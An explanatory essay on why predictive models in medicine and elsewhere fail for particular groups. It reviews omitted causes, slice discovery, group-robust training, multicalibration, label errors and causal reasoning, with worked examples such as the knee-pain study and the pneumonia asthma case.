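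Adding cases or training a separate model for each group does not remove errors of this kind. Khani and Liang suggest measuring the same quantity more than once, so "measuring more" can mean measuring an existing input better. For instance, a developer can use repeated exams to estimate how much of a score is luck and correct for it.

### Pain that the standard X-ray grade missed

Sometimes the missing information is already in the records, but nobody has extracted it. Black patients with knee osteoarthritis report more pain than other patients whose X-rays have the same severity grade. Radiologists assign this grade on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 to 4 and came from decades-old research on white British populations. The extra pain could come from outside the knee, such as from stress, or from knee damage that the grade does not capture.

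To separate these explanations, researchers trained a neural network to predict patients' own pain scores from their X-rays. The data came from 4,172 Americans who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. They trained and tuned the network on 2,877 of these people and tested it on the other 1,295. It received only the image, without the patient's race, income or education.

Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse on a 100-point scale. The gap was 9.7 points among patients with the same Kellgren–Lawrence grade and 6.1 points among those with the same score from the network, so the grade accounted for 9% of the gap and the network's score for 43%.

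| Groups compared | Share of the pain gap accounted for by the standard grade | Share accounted for by the network |
|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 8% | 30% |

The network could have done this by recognising race from the image and predicting more pain for Black patients. But its score still predicted pain after the researchers adjusted for race, income and education, and within each group it predicted pain better than the grade did.

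The network's input was the whole image instead of a five-level summary, and its target was what patients reported instead of what radiologists judged. Two results suggest that the richer input would have achieved little without the new target. For 22% of the observations, radiologists had also scored MRI scans, which show far more of the joint than an X-ray. Those scores accounted for only 2% of the racial gap in pain, compared with 52% for the network in the same subset. The researchers also trained a similar network to predict the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, and it reproduced the grade closely. A perfect copy of the grade would account for no more of the gap than the grade does.

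However, the new target could help only if the images held more information than the grade captured. The grade and 18 other features that radiologists look for explained 73% of the variation in the network's scores, but adjusting for all of them did not weaken the link between those scores and pain. The network's finer scale did not explain its advantage either, because its scores still accounted for 4.5 times as much of the racial gap in pain as the grade did when the researchers sorted them into five levels. The study does not show exactly how much the target and the input each contributed, because the researchers did not report how much of the gap the grade-predicting network explained. The results best fit the idea that the images held the information and the new target made the network use it.

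The choice of training patients also mattered. Networks trained on diverse samples reduced the racial gap 4.9 times as much as the grade did, while those trained on an equally large sample with no Black patients reduced it 2.3 times as much.

In a simulation, replacing the grade with the network's score raised the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for surgery from 11% to 22%. Whether those patients would benefit is unknown. The researchers could not tell which features the network relied on, and a feature that predicts pain may not cause it. More than half of the racial gap also remained, so some causes may lie outside the knee.

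### Adding recorded causes to a neural network

In other cases an omitted cause is recorded in a database, but the developers have not given it to the model. Economists and statisticians routinely add such causes to a regression as control variables. Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues extended the practice to neural networks in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, published in August 2026.

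The main example is a network that predicts alcohol misuse from brain scans. Misuse is associated with sex for social reasons, and a network can infer sex from a scan. It may therefore assign a higher risk to any male-looking brain, even one with no sign of the disorder.

The paper's first theorem describes this error. Suppose the average outcome is a constant plus an effect f(X) of the image and an effect h(Z) of the omitted variable. A network that minimises squared error using the image alone will learn

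**f(X) + E[h(Z) | X].**

The reasoning is the same as for the earlier expression g(X) + b E[Z | X], but the theorem also covers omitted causes with nonlinear effects. The extra term improves predictions in the training population. It becomes a fault when researchers want to know what the scan itself contributes, or when the link between Z and the outcome differs at the hospital using the model.

A common response is to force the network's predictions to be uncorrelated with Z. Pfeuffer and colleagues prove that this generally leaves some of the error, because subtracting the average prediction for each value of Z does not cancel the extra term for each image. This response can also remove real information. If age changes the brain and those changes raise the risk of alcohol misuse, the scan shows a real risk that is correlated with age.

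A large network trained with Z as another input can often reproduce Z's effect from the images in a limited sample, so the data do not determine how much of the outcome to credit to Z and how much to the images. Pfeuffer and colleagues therefore train the network on one part of the data and freeze everything except its last layer. They refit that layer together with the control variables on the other part, with a penalty on large coefficients. They then swap the parts, repeat, and average the results. To predict the outcome for a new image, they average over the values of Z in the population, so the prediction does not depend on the patient's own age or sex.

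In simulations with artificial images, the image effect estimated with controls approached the true one as the sample grew, however strongly Z affected the outcome. Without controls, an error remained that grew with the strength of Z's effect. The researchers also used brain scans from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, to predict high alcohol consumption. They resampled the training data to create an artificial link between age and drinking, then tested the models on a group without that link. AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen heavy drinker above a randomly chosen other person, fell from about 0.70 to 0.62 when the network trained on the distorted data without controls. Adding age as a control recovered most of the loss, but only when the two training stages used separate data.

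The method works only for causes that someone has recorded. If the record of Z is noisy, part of the error remains however large the sample, as Khani and Liang's result would suggest. The method also assumes that the effects of the image and the control variable add together, so it does not allow for a brain feature that is dangerous only at certain ages. The researchers knew which variable to control for because they created the confounding themselves, but a hospital often would not know.

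### Whether richer records close the gaps

Recent models can combine laboratory values, free text and images, so they omit less than the models of 2018. *Clinical value claims in multimodal AI outpace supporting evidence*, Feng's October 2026 audit of 177 medical studies, found that models with an added data source usually outperformed those without it. The median AUROC gain was 0.042 among the studies that reported it. The audit also found that many studies exaggerated the benefit by comparing the combined model with a weak alternative. The average gain was 0.080 in studies that had not tested every source on its own and 0.046 in those that had. None of the 177 studies had evaluated its model prospectively, on predictions made before the outcomes were known.

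A new variable can reduce average error without narrowing the gap between neighbourhoods. In the two neighbourhoods with noise of 21 and 9, a variable that removed 5 units from each would improve predictions on average in both but leave the difference at 12. The gap narrows only if the variable is more informative about the neighbourhood that the model serves worse. Extra inputs can sometimes even do harm.

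Intensive-care data show a similar pattern. *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Multimodal Public Electronic Health Records* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared models on 73,181 stays at the Boston hospital that supplied Chen and colleagues' notes. Adding radiology reports to vital signs and demographic data raised the AUROC for predicting deaths in hospital from 0.878 to 0.894. Chest X-rays added almost nothing, and using both was no better than using the reports alone. The fairness measures stayed roughly constant as inputs were added, and performance still varied by race and age.

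*One Size Fits None* (Roller, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports large gaps in a model that already combined admission notes, vital signs and demographic data from the same hospital. The model's precision-recall score, which summarises how well it picks out the patients who die without raising false alarms, was 0.62 for White patients, 0.45 for Black patients and 0.36 for Black women. A shortage of cases does not fully explain this, since the model did better for Asian and Hispanic patients, who were far fewer. Some of the difference comes from the measure itself, because precision-recall scores tend to be lower where deaths are rarer, and only 9% of the Black patients died, compared with 13% overall. On AUROC, which is less sensitive to death rates, the model scored 0.89 for White patients and 0.86 for Black patients, a much smaller gap.

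The same researchers give a more direct example of a missing input in a model that sorts emergency patients by urgency. It recognised 86% of the most urgent cases overall, but only 67% among patients with no recorded age. Those patients may have differed in other ways, and about 30% of the urgency labels were wrong, so the missing age is only a likely explanation.

*Equitable Electronic Health Record Prediction with FAME* (Hooman and Wu, 2025) reports the most favourable result for richer records. Its method combines clinical notes with structured records and weights each source by its contribution to fairness. Across several prediction tasks, it compared well with other methods on predictive performance and fairness. But the training objective rewarded smaller fairness gaps, so the improvement cannot be credited to the additional information alone.

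## The view that failing groups can be found and corrected without knowing the cause

Measuring more helps only if someone knows what to measure. Some researchers think developers can start from the errors instead. Anyone with labelled cases can see where a model's predictions are wrong and adjust those predictions without knowing which variable is missing. The Dutch researchers did roughly this when they refitted the national health payment formula for two self-reported health groups.

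The approach suits hospitals and companies that buy finished models, because many of its methods need only the model's predictions and a set of labelled cases. The developer or buyer must first find the groups in which the model fails, then correct the predictions for those groups.

### Untreated patients in a chest X-ray dataset

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, which doctors commonly treat by inserting a tube called a chest drain. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a neural network for detecting pneumothorax and 13 other conditions. The network's dataset contained 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients, and the labels did not record whether a patient had a drain.

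A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the cases of pneumothorax (collapsed lung) it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the test set for drains. The network's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Its positive predictions were correct 90% of the time when there was a drain and 60% of the time when there was not.

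The overall figure looked good because 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, which meant doctors had already diagnosed and treated them. The network did worst on untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports the same pattern in a later experiment, with an AUROC of 0.85 for cases with drains and 0.77 for cases without.

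Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call it hidden stratification when a labelled class contains unlabelled subsets and the model handles some of them much worse than others. They compare three ways to detect it. In the first, experts list the important subsets in advance and label them in the test data. This showed that a hip-fracture model detected 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of subtle ones. The method can't reveal a subset the experts didn't think of.

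In the second method, which exposed the drains, an expert looks through the errors for a pattern. This depends on the expert's ability to spot one, and a rare but dangerous subset may produce too few errors to notice.

The third method uses an algorithm to search for failing groups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered pneumothorax images by the network's internal representation of each image, then compared the clusters' error rates. Only 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster, although the algorithm had no information about drains. On a dataset of bone and joint X-rays, the technique failed to separate the subsets the researchers already knew about.

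Newer models have similar problems. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes models that combine images with text and fail on particular diagnoses despite good overall accuracy. Because labels taken from written reports can be wrong, the main test was repeated on a dataset in which a radiologist had outlined every pneumothorax.

### How an algorithm searches for failing groups

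A slice is a set of cases that share some property, and slice discovery is the automated search for slices on which a model performs badly. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) presents a widely used method with three steps.

Domino first converts each input into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar inputs have similar lists. It uses a separate network trained on pairs of images and text, so a photograph of a snowy road and the phrase "a snowy road" should have similar embeddings.

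Second, it sorts the cases into slices with a mixture model, a statistical model in which every case comes from one of several overlapping clusters. Each slice has its own typical embedding, mix of true labels and mix of predictions. The likelihood of a case is

**the sum over slices of P(slice) × P(embedding | slice) × [P(label | slice) × P(prediction | slice)]^γ.**

The algorithm adjusts the slices until the observed cases are as likely as possible. Because the formula includes both labels and predictions, a slice tends to contain one kind of error, such as collapsed lungs that the network classified as healthy. A larger γ gives the kind of error more weight relative to the similarity of the images.

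Third, Domino describes each slice in words. It averages the embeddings in the slice, subtracts the average embedding for the slice's most common class, and picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the remainder. If the slice contains cars in snow, subtracting the average car embedding should leave something close to the embedding for "snow".

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings built from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each setting had a known slice on which the model did badly because the slice was rare, had unreliable labels, or broke a correlation that held elsewhere in the data, as untreated pneumothorax does. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs with slices that broke a correlation, a much simpler method did better by grouping cases by their true label and the model's prediction.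 Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like Domino could give users a false sense of security, since a model may be failing on slices they missed.

### Whether people draw the right conclusions

A developer who wants to collect more data or restrict a model's use has to describe the failing group correctly. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether slice discovery helps people do this. They trained a model to recognise objects in photographs and showed its failures to 15 computer science students. Each student saw 12 slices of 20 images each and wrote down the group they thought the model did badly on.

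The researchers then collected other images that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the object in general. They found enough matching images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the images | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot, another slice-discovery method | 49% |
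| Random selection of the model's errors | 35% |

Only the difference between Domino and random selection was statistically significant. With either tool, users were often wrong about where the model failed.

Descriptions of slices that looked consistent were no more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 images matched what the student had written, the description was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all the slices from the two tools. Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the tools select for errors. Even if a model usually recognises trains at night, a slice might contain 20 night-time trains that it missed, and a user would wrongly conclude that darkness was the problem. Three students saw each slice, and all three described the same group for only 25% of the slices.

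A developer should treat a newly found failing group as a hypothesis and test it on new cases. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) does this for a reported gap between men and women in pneumothorax detection. The gap was clear in an ordinary test set but no longer statistically significant when chest drains were equally common in both sexes, so a correction based on sex would have targeted the wrong group.

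### Finding the groups that lose accuracy after deployment

A model may work for a group in the setting where it was developed but fail for the same group elsewhere. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proposes SHIFT, a set of tests for finding these groups. The tests compare labelled cases from the original and new settings.

Let Z₀(x) be the model's expected error for people with inputs x in the original setting, and Z₁(x) the same quantity in the new setting. Write E₀ and E₁ for averages over the people in each setting. The change in a group A's average error is then

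**E₁[Z₁ − Z₀ | A] + (E₁[Z₀ | A] − E₀[Z₀ | A]).**

The first term measures the effect of a conditional shift, in which people with the same records now have different outcomes. An omitted cause can produce such a shift by becoming more common. The second term measures the effect of a change in the mix of people within the group, such as a larger share of patients whose outcomes were always hard to predict.

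The user chooses the smallest group worth considering and the largest acceptable loss of accuracy, τ. For each term, SHIFT then tests whether any group of at least that size has lost more than τ. Searching many groups will turn up some that look bad by chance, so SHIFT uses one part of the data to find a suspicious group, such as everyone whose estimated Z₁ − Z₀ is above τ, and the other part to test whether the loss in that group is real.

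If the first round of tests finds a failing group, SHIFT runs a second round to look for an explanation. It takes a few variables at a time, calculates how much accuracy would have changed if only those variables had shifted, and flags them as a possible explanation unless the data rule them out. With little data, the tests can rule out very little, so a flagged variable may not be the real explanation.

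In simulations with 8,000 cases from each setting, SHIFT detected a harmful conditional shift in 56% of trials and a harmful change in the mix of people in 94%. The best standard test detected them in 26% and 46%.

Singh and colleagues also applied SHIFT to a model that predicted hospital readmissions. When they moved the model from an academic hospital to one serving poorer patients, accuracy fell by 6.1% on average but by 15.4% in a group containing 41.8% of the new patients. SHIFT flagged the number of emergency visits. The researchers checked how each hospital had extracted that variable, found that the definitions differed, and corrected the discrepancy. The test for a change in the mix of patients then no longer showed a significant loss. The researchers had found the failing group without a theory of the cause, and finding it helped them identify the cause.

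In their other example, a model trained on census data from Nebraska predicted who had public health insurance in Louisiana, with an AUROC of 0.692. Retraining it for everyone raised this to 0.730, and updating it only for the group and variables that SHIFT had identified raised it to 0.748. The confidence intervals for the two updates overlap, so the targeted one may not be better overall. But retraining for everyone seemed to harm one subgroup, where the AUROC was 0.418, compared with 0.664 after the targeted update, although both figures are imprecise.

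A newer method starts with the correction. In *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026) keep the original model fixed and use data from the new setting to learn an adjustment that involves as few variables as possible. These are the variables whose relation to the outcome seems to have changed. In hospital data, the method indicated that respiratory failure had become a weaker sign of COVID-19 hospitalisation after the Omicron variant arrived.

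### Training for the worst-performing group

Once developers know which groups a model fails, they can train a new one to do better on them. Standard training can sacrifice a small group for a slight improvement in the average loss. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

**minimise, over all models, the largest of the groups' average losses.**

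Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, give an algorithm for this. It assigns each group a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a training case and note its group g.
2. Multiply the weight of g by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size, and rescale all the weights so that they again add up to one.
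3. Adjust the model to reduce the loss on that case, by an amount proportional to the weight of g.

Groups with high losses get more weight in training, so they influence the model more until another group does worse. The developer has to know the group of every training case, but the finished model can make predictions without this information.

At first, group DRO often did little better than standard training. Large neural networks can fit their training data perfectly, so every group's training loss falls to near zero and there is no worst group for the algorithm to give more weight. The failures appear only on new cases. Group DRO worked well once the researchers prevented a perfect fit, either by penalising large coefficients much more heavily than usual or by stopping training early.

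"Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts" compares group DRO, which trains a model to reduce its loss on the worst-performing group, with standard training and with upweighting, a simpler remedy that samples every group equally often. The comparison uses three datasets. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, few of whom are blond men, and MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences that may contradict each other. The paper tunes all three methods over a range of settings and keeps the version of each that did best for its worst group on validation data.

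| Dataset | Standard training, average accuracy | Group DRO, average accuracy | Standard training, worst group | Upweighting, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group DRO improved the worst group's accuracy by 11 to 41 percentage points and lowered average accuracy by 1 to 4. Upweighting achieved most of this gain on the two image datasets, but on MultiNLI it was slightly worse than standard training.

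These are favourable conditions for Group DRO, because Sagawa and colleagues already knew what would mislead the models and used that knowledge to define the groups. A developer without it would have to take the groups from an expert's audit or slice discovery, along with their mistakes.

### Correcting predictions one group at a time

Multicalibration doesn't require a developer to know in advance which groups are failing. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, start from a long list of groups that can overlap, such as every group definable by a combination of four recorded attributes. A model is multicalibrated if it is calibrated, to within a small tolerance α, in every group on the list. For each group S and each predicted probability v,

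**|average outcome among members of S with prediction v, minus v| ≤ α.**

The algorithm works on the predictions of any existing model:

1. Round the predictions to a fixed set of levels.
2. Look for a group and a prediction level where the average outcome differs from the prediction by more than α, ignoring sets with very few people.
3. Shift the predictions for those people by the difference, keeping them between 0 and 1.
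4. Repeat until no such set remains.

Suppose a hospital's model predicts a 30% risk of readmission for each of 1,000 patients, and 300 of them are readmitted, so the model is calibrated for the patients as a whole. The list contains four groups (older, younger, rural and urban patients), and α is 5 percentage points.

The algorithm first checks age. Of the 500 older patients, 38% were readmitted, so it raises their predictions from 30% to 38%. The rate for the 500 younger patients was 22%, so it lowers their predictions to 22%. It then checks rural and urban patients at each of the new levels. Among patients with a prediction of 38%, the rates were 50% in rural areas and 30% in urban areas, and both differ from 38% by more than the tolerance. Among those with a prediction of 22%, the rates were 25% and 20%, both within the tolerance.

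| Patients | Number | Readmitted | Original prediction | After correcting by age | Final prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, rural | 200 | 50% | 30% | 38% | 50% |
| Older, urban | 300 | 30% | 30% | 38% | 30% |
| Younger, rural | 200 | 25% | 30% | 22% | 22% |
| Younger, urban | 300 | 20% | 30% | 22% | 22% |

A final check finds no gap above 5 points, so the algorithm stops. It has corrected a serious underestimate for older rural patients without any information about why they return to hospital so often. That group was not on the list, but the algorithm reached it because the first correction had given older patients their own prediction level. Calibration is guaranteed only for groups on the list.

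The corrections also make the model more accurate. Shifting the predictions for a share s of the population by their average error d lowers the average squared error by s × d². In the example, the average squared error falls from 0.2100 to 0.2036 after the age correction and to 0.1988 at the end. Each correction lowers the error by at least a fixed amount, and the error can't fall below zero, so the algorithm must eventually stop. Group DRO, by contrast, usually improves results for the worst group at some loss of average accuracy.

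A longer list of groups does not require much more data. The number of cases needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, so a million groups need about twice as many cases as a thousand. Computing time is a bigger obstacle, since in general it grows in proportion to the length of the list. The number of cases also depends on the permitted error, ε. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) cites a recent proof that it must grow roughly with the cube of 1/ε. Halving the permitted error therefore takes about eight times as much data.

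### Whether the correction beats good standard training

A well-trained model may need little correction. If shifting the predictions for some group would lower the squared error, a large enough network trained to minimise that error could already have learned the shift. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) bases its theory on this connection.

Experiments partly support this view. In *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025), correction generally reduced multicalibration error, although some uncorrected models already had so little that no method could improve them much. Correction also requires cases that the developer could otherwise have used for training. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) describes benchmarks on which training on all the data and applying an ordinary calibration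 method, such as isotonic regression, produced better calibration within groups than holding data back to correct them. The ordinary method adjusts scores for the population as a whole, without using group membership.

The most favourable report from industry is *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025), which presents a multicalibration method that Meta uses in hundreds of its models. The method does not need a list of protected groups, and the paper reports that it often improves other measures of performance. A company with billions of cases can set some aside for the correction much more easily than a hospital with a few thousand.

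### Errors that the labels share

All these methods compare predictions with recorded labels, so they cannot detect errors in the labels. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that multicalibration does not address unfair data. The health-cost algorithm, for instance, passed a calibration check on cost, and correcting its cost predictions for each group would not have stopped it from understating the needs of patients with poor access to care.

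Labels produced by AI can have the same fault. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) used a language model to label 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not, to estimate how much more remote jobs pay. The labels would have passed the usual check, which is to read a sample of the postings marked as remote and count the mistakes. Even among the postings that the employer's own entry suggested were wrongly marked as remote, 86% turned out to be remote when someone read the text.

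But the model had missed 55% of the remote jobs. It usually recognised short postings that mentioned remote work at the top, but often missed long ones that mentioned it once, further down. Long postings tend to advertise better-paid jobs, so the missed remote jobs paid about 8% more than similar ones that the model had caught.

These misses distorted the estimate by moving well-paid jobs from the remote group to the comparison group. The labels gave a difference in log pay of 0.086 (about 9%), while the corrected figure was 0.14 (about 15%). About two-thirds of the bias arose because the missed jobs were unusually well paid. That part would have disappeared if the model had missed the same number of jobs at random.

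As with other faulty labels, more data would not have removed the bias. Farahat drew 200 new samples of the same size from the data, and the 95% confidence interval based on the labels excluded the true value in every sample.

A group-by-group correction that used these labels would have treated the missed jobs as office jobs. Supporters can reply that the same search works with better labels, and that a modest number of them may be enough. Farahat's remedy was an audit in which two readers, who could not see the salaries, read a sample of postings from both the remote and non-remote groups. Farahat then used the difference between their answers and the model's labels to correct the estimate for the full dataset. An auditor with those answers could also have checked long and short postings separately and found where the misses were.

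Accurate labels are sometimes too expensive even for a sample. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) uses weaker, indirect labels to correct models and reports improvements on tables, images and online comments. This can make correction cheaper, but someone still has to know how the weak labels relate to the truth, and in the LinkedIn study nobody knew that before the audit.

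### Groups that the inputs cannot identify

Multicalibration can correct the estimates for a group only if the inputs help to identify its members. In the earlier example, the unrecorded condition is independent of the inputs, so multicalibration would find nothing to correct, and the estimates would stay 9 units too low for the affected tenth.

Group DRO can reduce the worst group's error in this case if researchers have recorded the condition for the training cases, but the result is unattractive. The model still has to give people with the same inputs the same estimate, so to minimize the worst group's error it would add 5 units to everyone's estimate instead of 1. The estimates would then be 5 units too low for the affected tenth and 5 too high for everyone else, and the average squared error would rise from 9 to 25.

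Defenders of this view reply that inputs often contain much more than anyone has recorded separately. The chest X-ray dataset had no column for drains, but the drains were visible in the images, and both a radiologist and a clustering algorithm could use them to separate the patients. They argue that fewer groups remain impossible to find as inputs become more detailed.

Information in the raw input can still disappear before the search begins. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that slice discovery usually clusters embeddings, and that developers train networks to ignore details irrelevant to the task, such as how the image was acquired. If those details cause the errors, the affected images may not form a cluster.

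A tool called G-AUDIT, built by a team from the US Food and Drug Administration and Johns Hopkins, examines a dataset before anyone trains a model on it. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (August 2026) gives the example of skin photographs from two clinics. The cancer clinic used a different camera and often placed a ruler beside the lesion, so a model could learn to associate rulers with cancer and then fail on a patient's own smartphone photo. In one image dataset, G-AUDIT rated image height, image width and year of collection as the attributes most likely to cause bias.

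## The view that prediction must be replaced by causal reasoning

A model can have a sound target, detailed inputs and accurate predictions for every group, and still lead to bad decisions. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) observe that developers design many automated decision systems to solve prediction problems. But the people who use these systems have to choose an action. Advocates of causal reasoning argue that a score used to make that choice should estimate what the action would change. An accurate forecast reflects only what happened to similar people under past decisions.

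*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes two students who are both likely to drop out. One is struggling academically and the other plans to move to a different city. Extra support is much more likely to keep the struggling student enrolled, but a model that predicts dropout can give both students the same score.

Let Y₁ be a person's outcome with some treatment and Y₀ the outcome without it. Nobody can observe both for the same person. To decide whom to treat, a hospital needs the average effect of the treatment on people with inputs X,

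**E[Y₁ − Y₀ | X].**

A standard model estimates the average outcome under past practice instead. If doctors treated a share π(X) of the people with inputs X, and their choice among those people had nothing to do with the outcome, that average is

**E[Y | X] = π(X) E[Y₁ | X] + (1 − π(X)) E[Y₀ | X].**

The same average outcome can occur with very different treatment effects. A predicted death rate of 5% may describe patients who were never in danger, or patients who would mostly have died without treatment.

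### The asthma patients who looked safe

In the 1990s an American project tested whether machine learning could help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adults from 78 hospitals. The models used up to 46 facts about each patient, including age, other illnesses and laboratory results, to predict death in hospital. About 11% of the patients died.

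All eight models did well by the usual standards. Of the roughly 30% of test patients each model rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% died.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a method that produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The method learned this rule because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than pneumonia patients in general, although their risk would have been much higher without hospital care.

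A causal diagram of the case has three arrows. One runs from asthma to death, because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Another runs from asthma to intensive care, and the third runs from intensive care to death, because the care prevents deaths. The models had asthma as an input but not intensive care, so they combined the danger of asthma and the benefit of intensive care in a single number. Because the benefit was larger, asthma appeared to lower the risk of death.

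Some hypothetical death rates show where the resulting error falls.

| Patients | Death rate in the hospital records | Death rate if treated at home | Error when the model guides home treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 6% | 25% | 19 points too low |
| Without asthma | 11% | 13% | 2 points too low |

A doctor who followed the model would send the asthma patients home first. Sending them home would cause 19 more deaths per 100 patients, compared with 2 more per 100 for the other patients.

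The remedies in the previous sections would not have caught this error. Death is the right outcome to predict, and it is recorded accurately. The model is calibrated for asthma patients under the care they received, so a group-by-group correction would change nothing. More patients would not have helped, because Cooper and colleagues found that their neural network improved little after about 3,000 training cases, and they already had 9,847.

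Cooper and colleagues recognised that, because their database contained only hospital patients, they had to assume that anyone with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. That assumption does not hold for asthma patients.

The project's neural networks were its most accurate models. On one dataset their AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each input a weight. The researchers still decided not to use the networks on patients. They could have fixed the asthma problem, but they could not inspect the networks for similar ones. For example, pregnant women also receive aggressive treatment, so a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk.

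Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues reanalyzed the data on the 14,199 patients with a model that adds up a separate curve for each input and for a few pairs of inputs. Its AUROC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression's 0.843, and doctors could inspect every curve. Asthma again appeared to lower risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps because these patients also receive earlier and more aggressive care.

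An expert can delete the asthma term or change it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. This makes the model safer, but the new number comes from the expert's judgement, since the data contain no asthma patients treated at home. The repair also depends on someone noticing the error. Doctors could see that the asthma rule contradicted what they knew, but they would have had more trouble spotting a term that had the right sign and was much too small.

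Whether the original model is wrong depends on its use. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) describes it as correct for a health insurer but says it needs repair before doctors use it to make treatment decisions. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under the care they normally get.

### Outcomes that past decisions hide

The pneumonia records are an example of selective labels, because doctors' earlier decisions determined which outcomes the researchers could see. Lenders and employers have the same problem. Wang and colleagues point out that the lending company Upstart sees defaults only among people who received loans, and that the hiring company HireVue trains its models on people whom employers have already hired.

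Suppose 100 defendants have identical records, but 20 of them made threats in the courtroom that nobody wrote down. If the court released everyone, 60% of those 20 and 10% of the other 80 would reoffend before trial, which is 12 + 8 = 20 people. The judge hears the threats and detains 15 of the 20. Of the 85 people released, 3 + 8 = 11 reoffend, or 13%.

A model trained on these outcomes predicts a 13% risk for anyone with this record. If the court then releases all such defendants, 20% will reoffend. The error is concentrated among the 15 defendants the judge would have detained, whose true risk is 60%. A test on past releases would not reveal this error, because none of those 15 people has a recorded outcome.

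*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, works around this problem by using differences in how often judges release defendants. If courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Researchers can then use the lenient judges' cases to observe outcomes for the kinds of defendants strict judges would have detained.

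For example, suppose two judges each receive 1,000 cases at random. The strict judge releases 700 defendants, of whom 70 reoffend. The lenient judge releases 900. The researchers use the algorithm to pick the 200 of those 900 with the highest predicted risk, and treat them as detained. They know how the remaining 700 behaved, because the lenient judge released all of them. If 52 of them reoffended, then detaining the 200 as well would have meant that 18 fewer defendants reoffended than under the strict judge, with the same number of people in jail.

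The comparison works only for policies at least as strict as the lenient judge's. Nobody knows what the 100 defendants that judge detained would have done if released, so the method cannot test an algorithm that would release them. It also fails if courts send different kinds of cases to different judges.

In the researchers' simulation, the algorithm's decisions reduced every category of crime, including violent crime. The court could achieve these gains while reducing the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail. The researchers found similar results in a national dataset. They conclude that machine learning can be valuable in such settings, but only if researchers make the link between predictions and decisions explicit and estimate what would have happened under different decisions.

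### Accurate predictions that cause harm

Selective labels make it hard to judge a model before anyone uses it. Once doctors use it, its predictions can change the outcomes that researchers later evaluate it against. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model can harm patients and appear more accurate as a result.

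Their example is a hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to reduce overtreatment. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and then gives radiotherapy only to patients with a good prognosis. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse prognosis, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients who benefited most.

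Suppose half the patients have each kind of tumour, and radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing ones.

| Tumour | Survival when everyone had radiotherapy | Survival under the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60% |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 20% |

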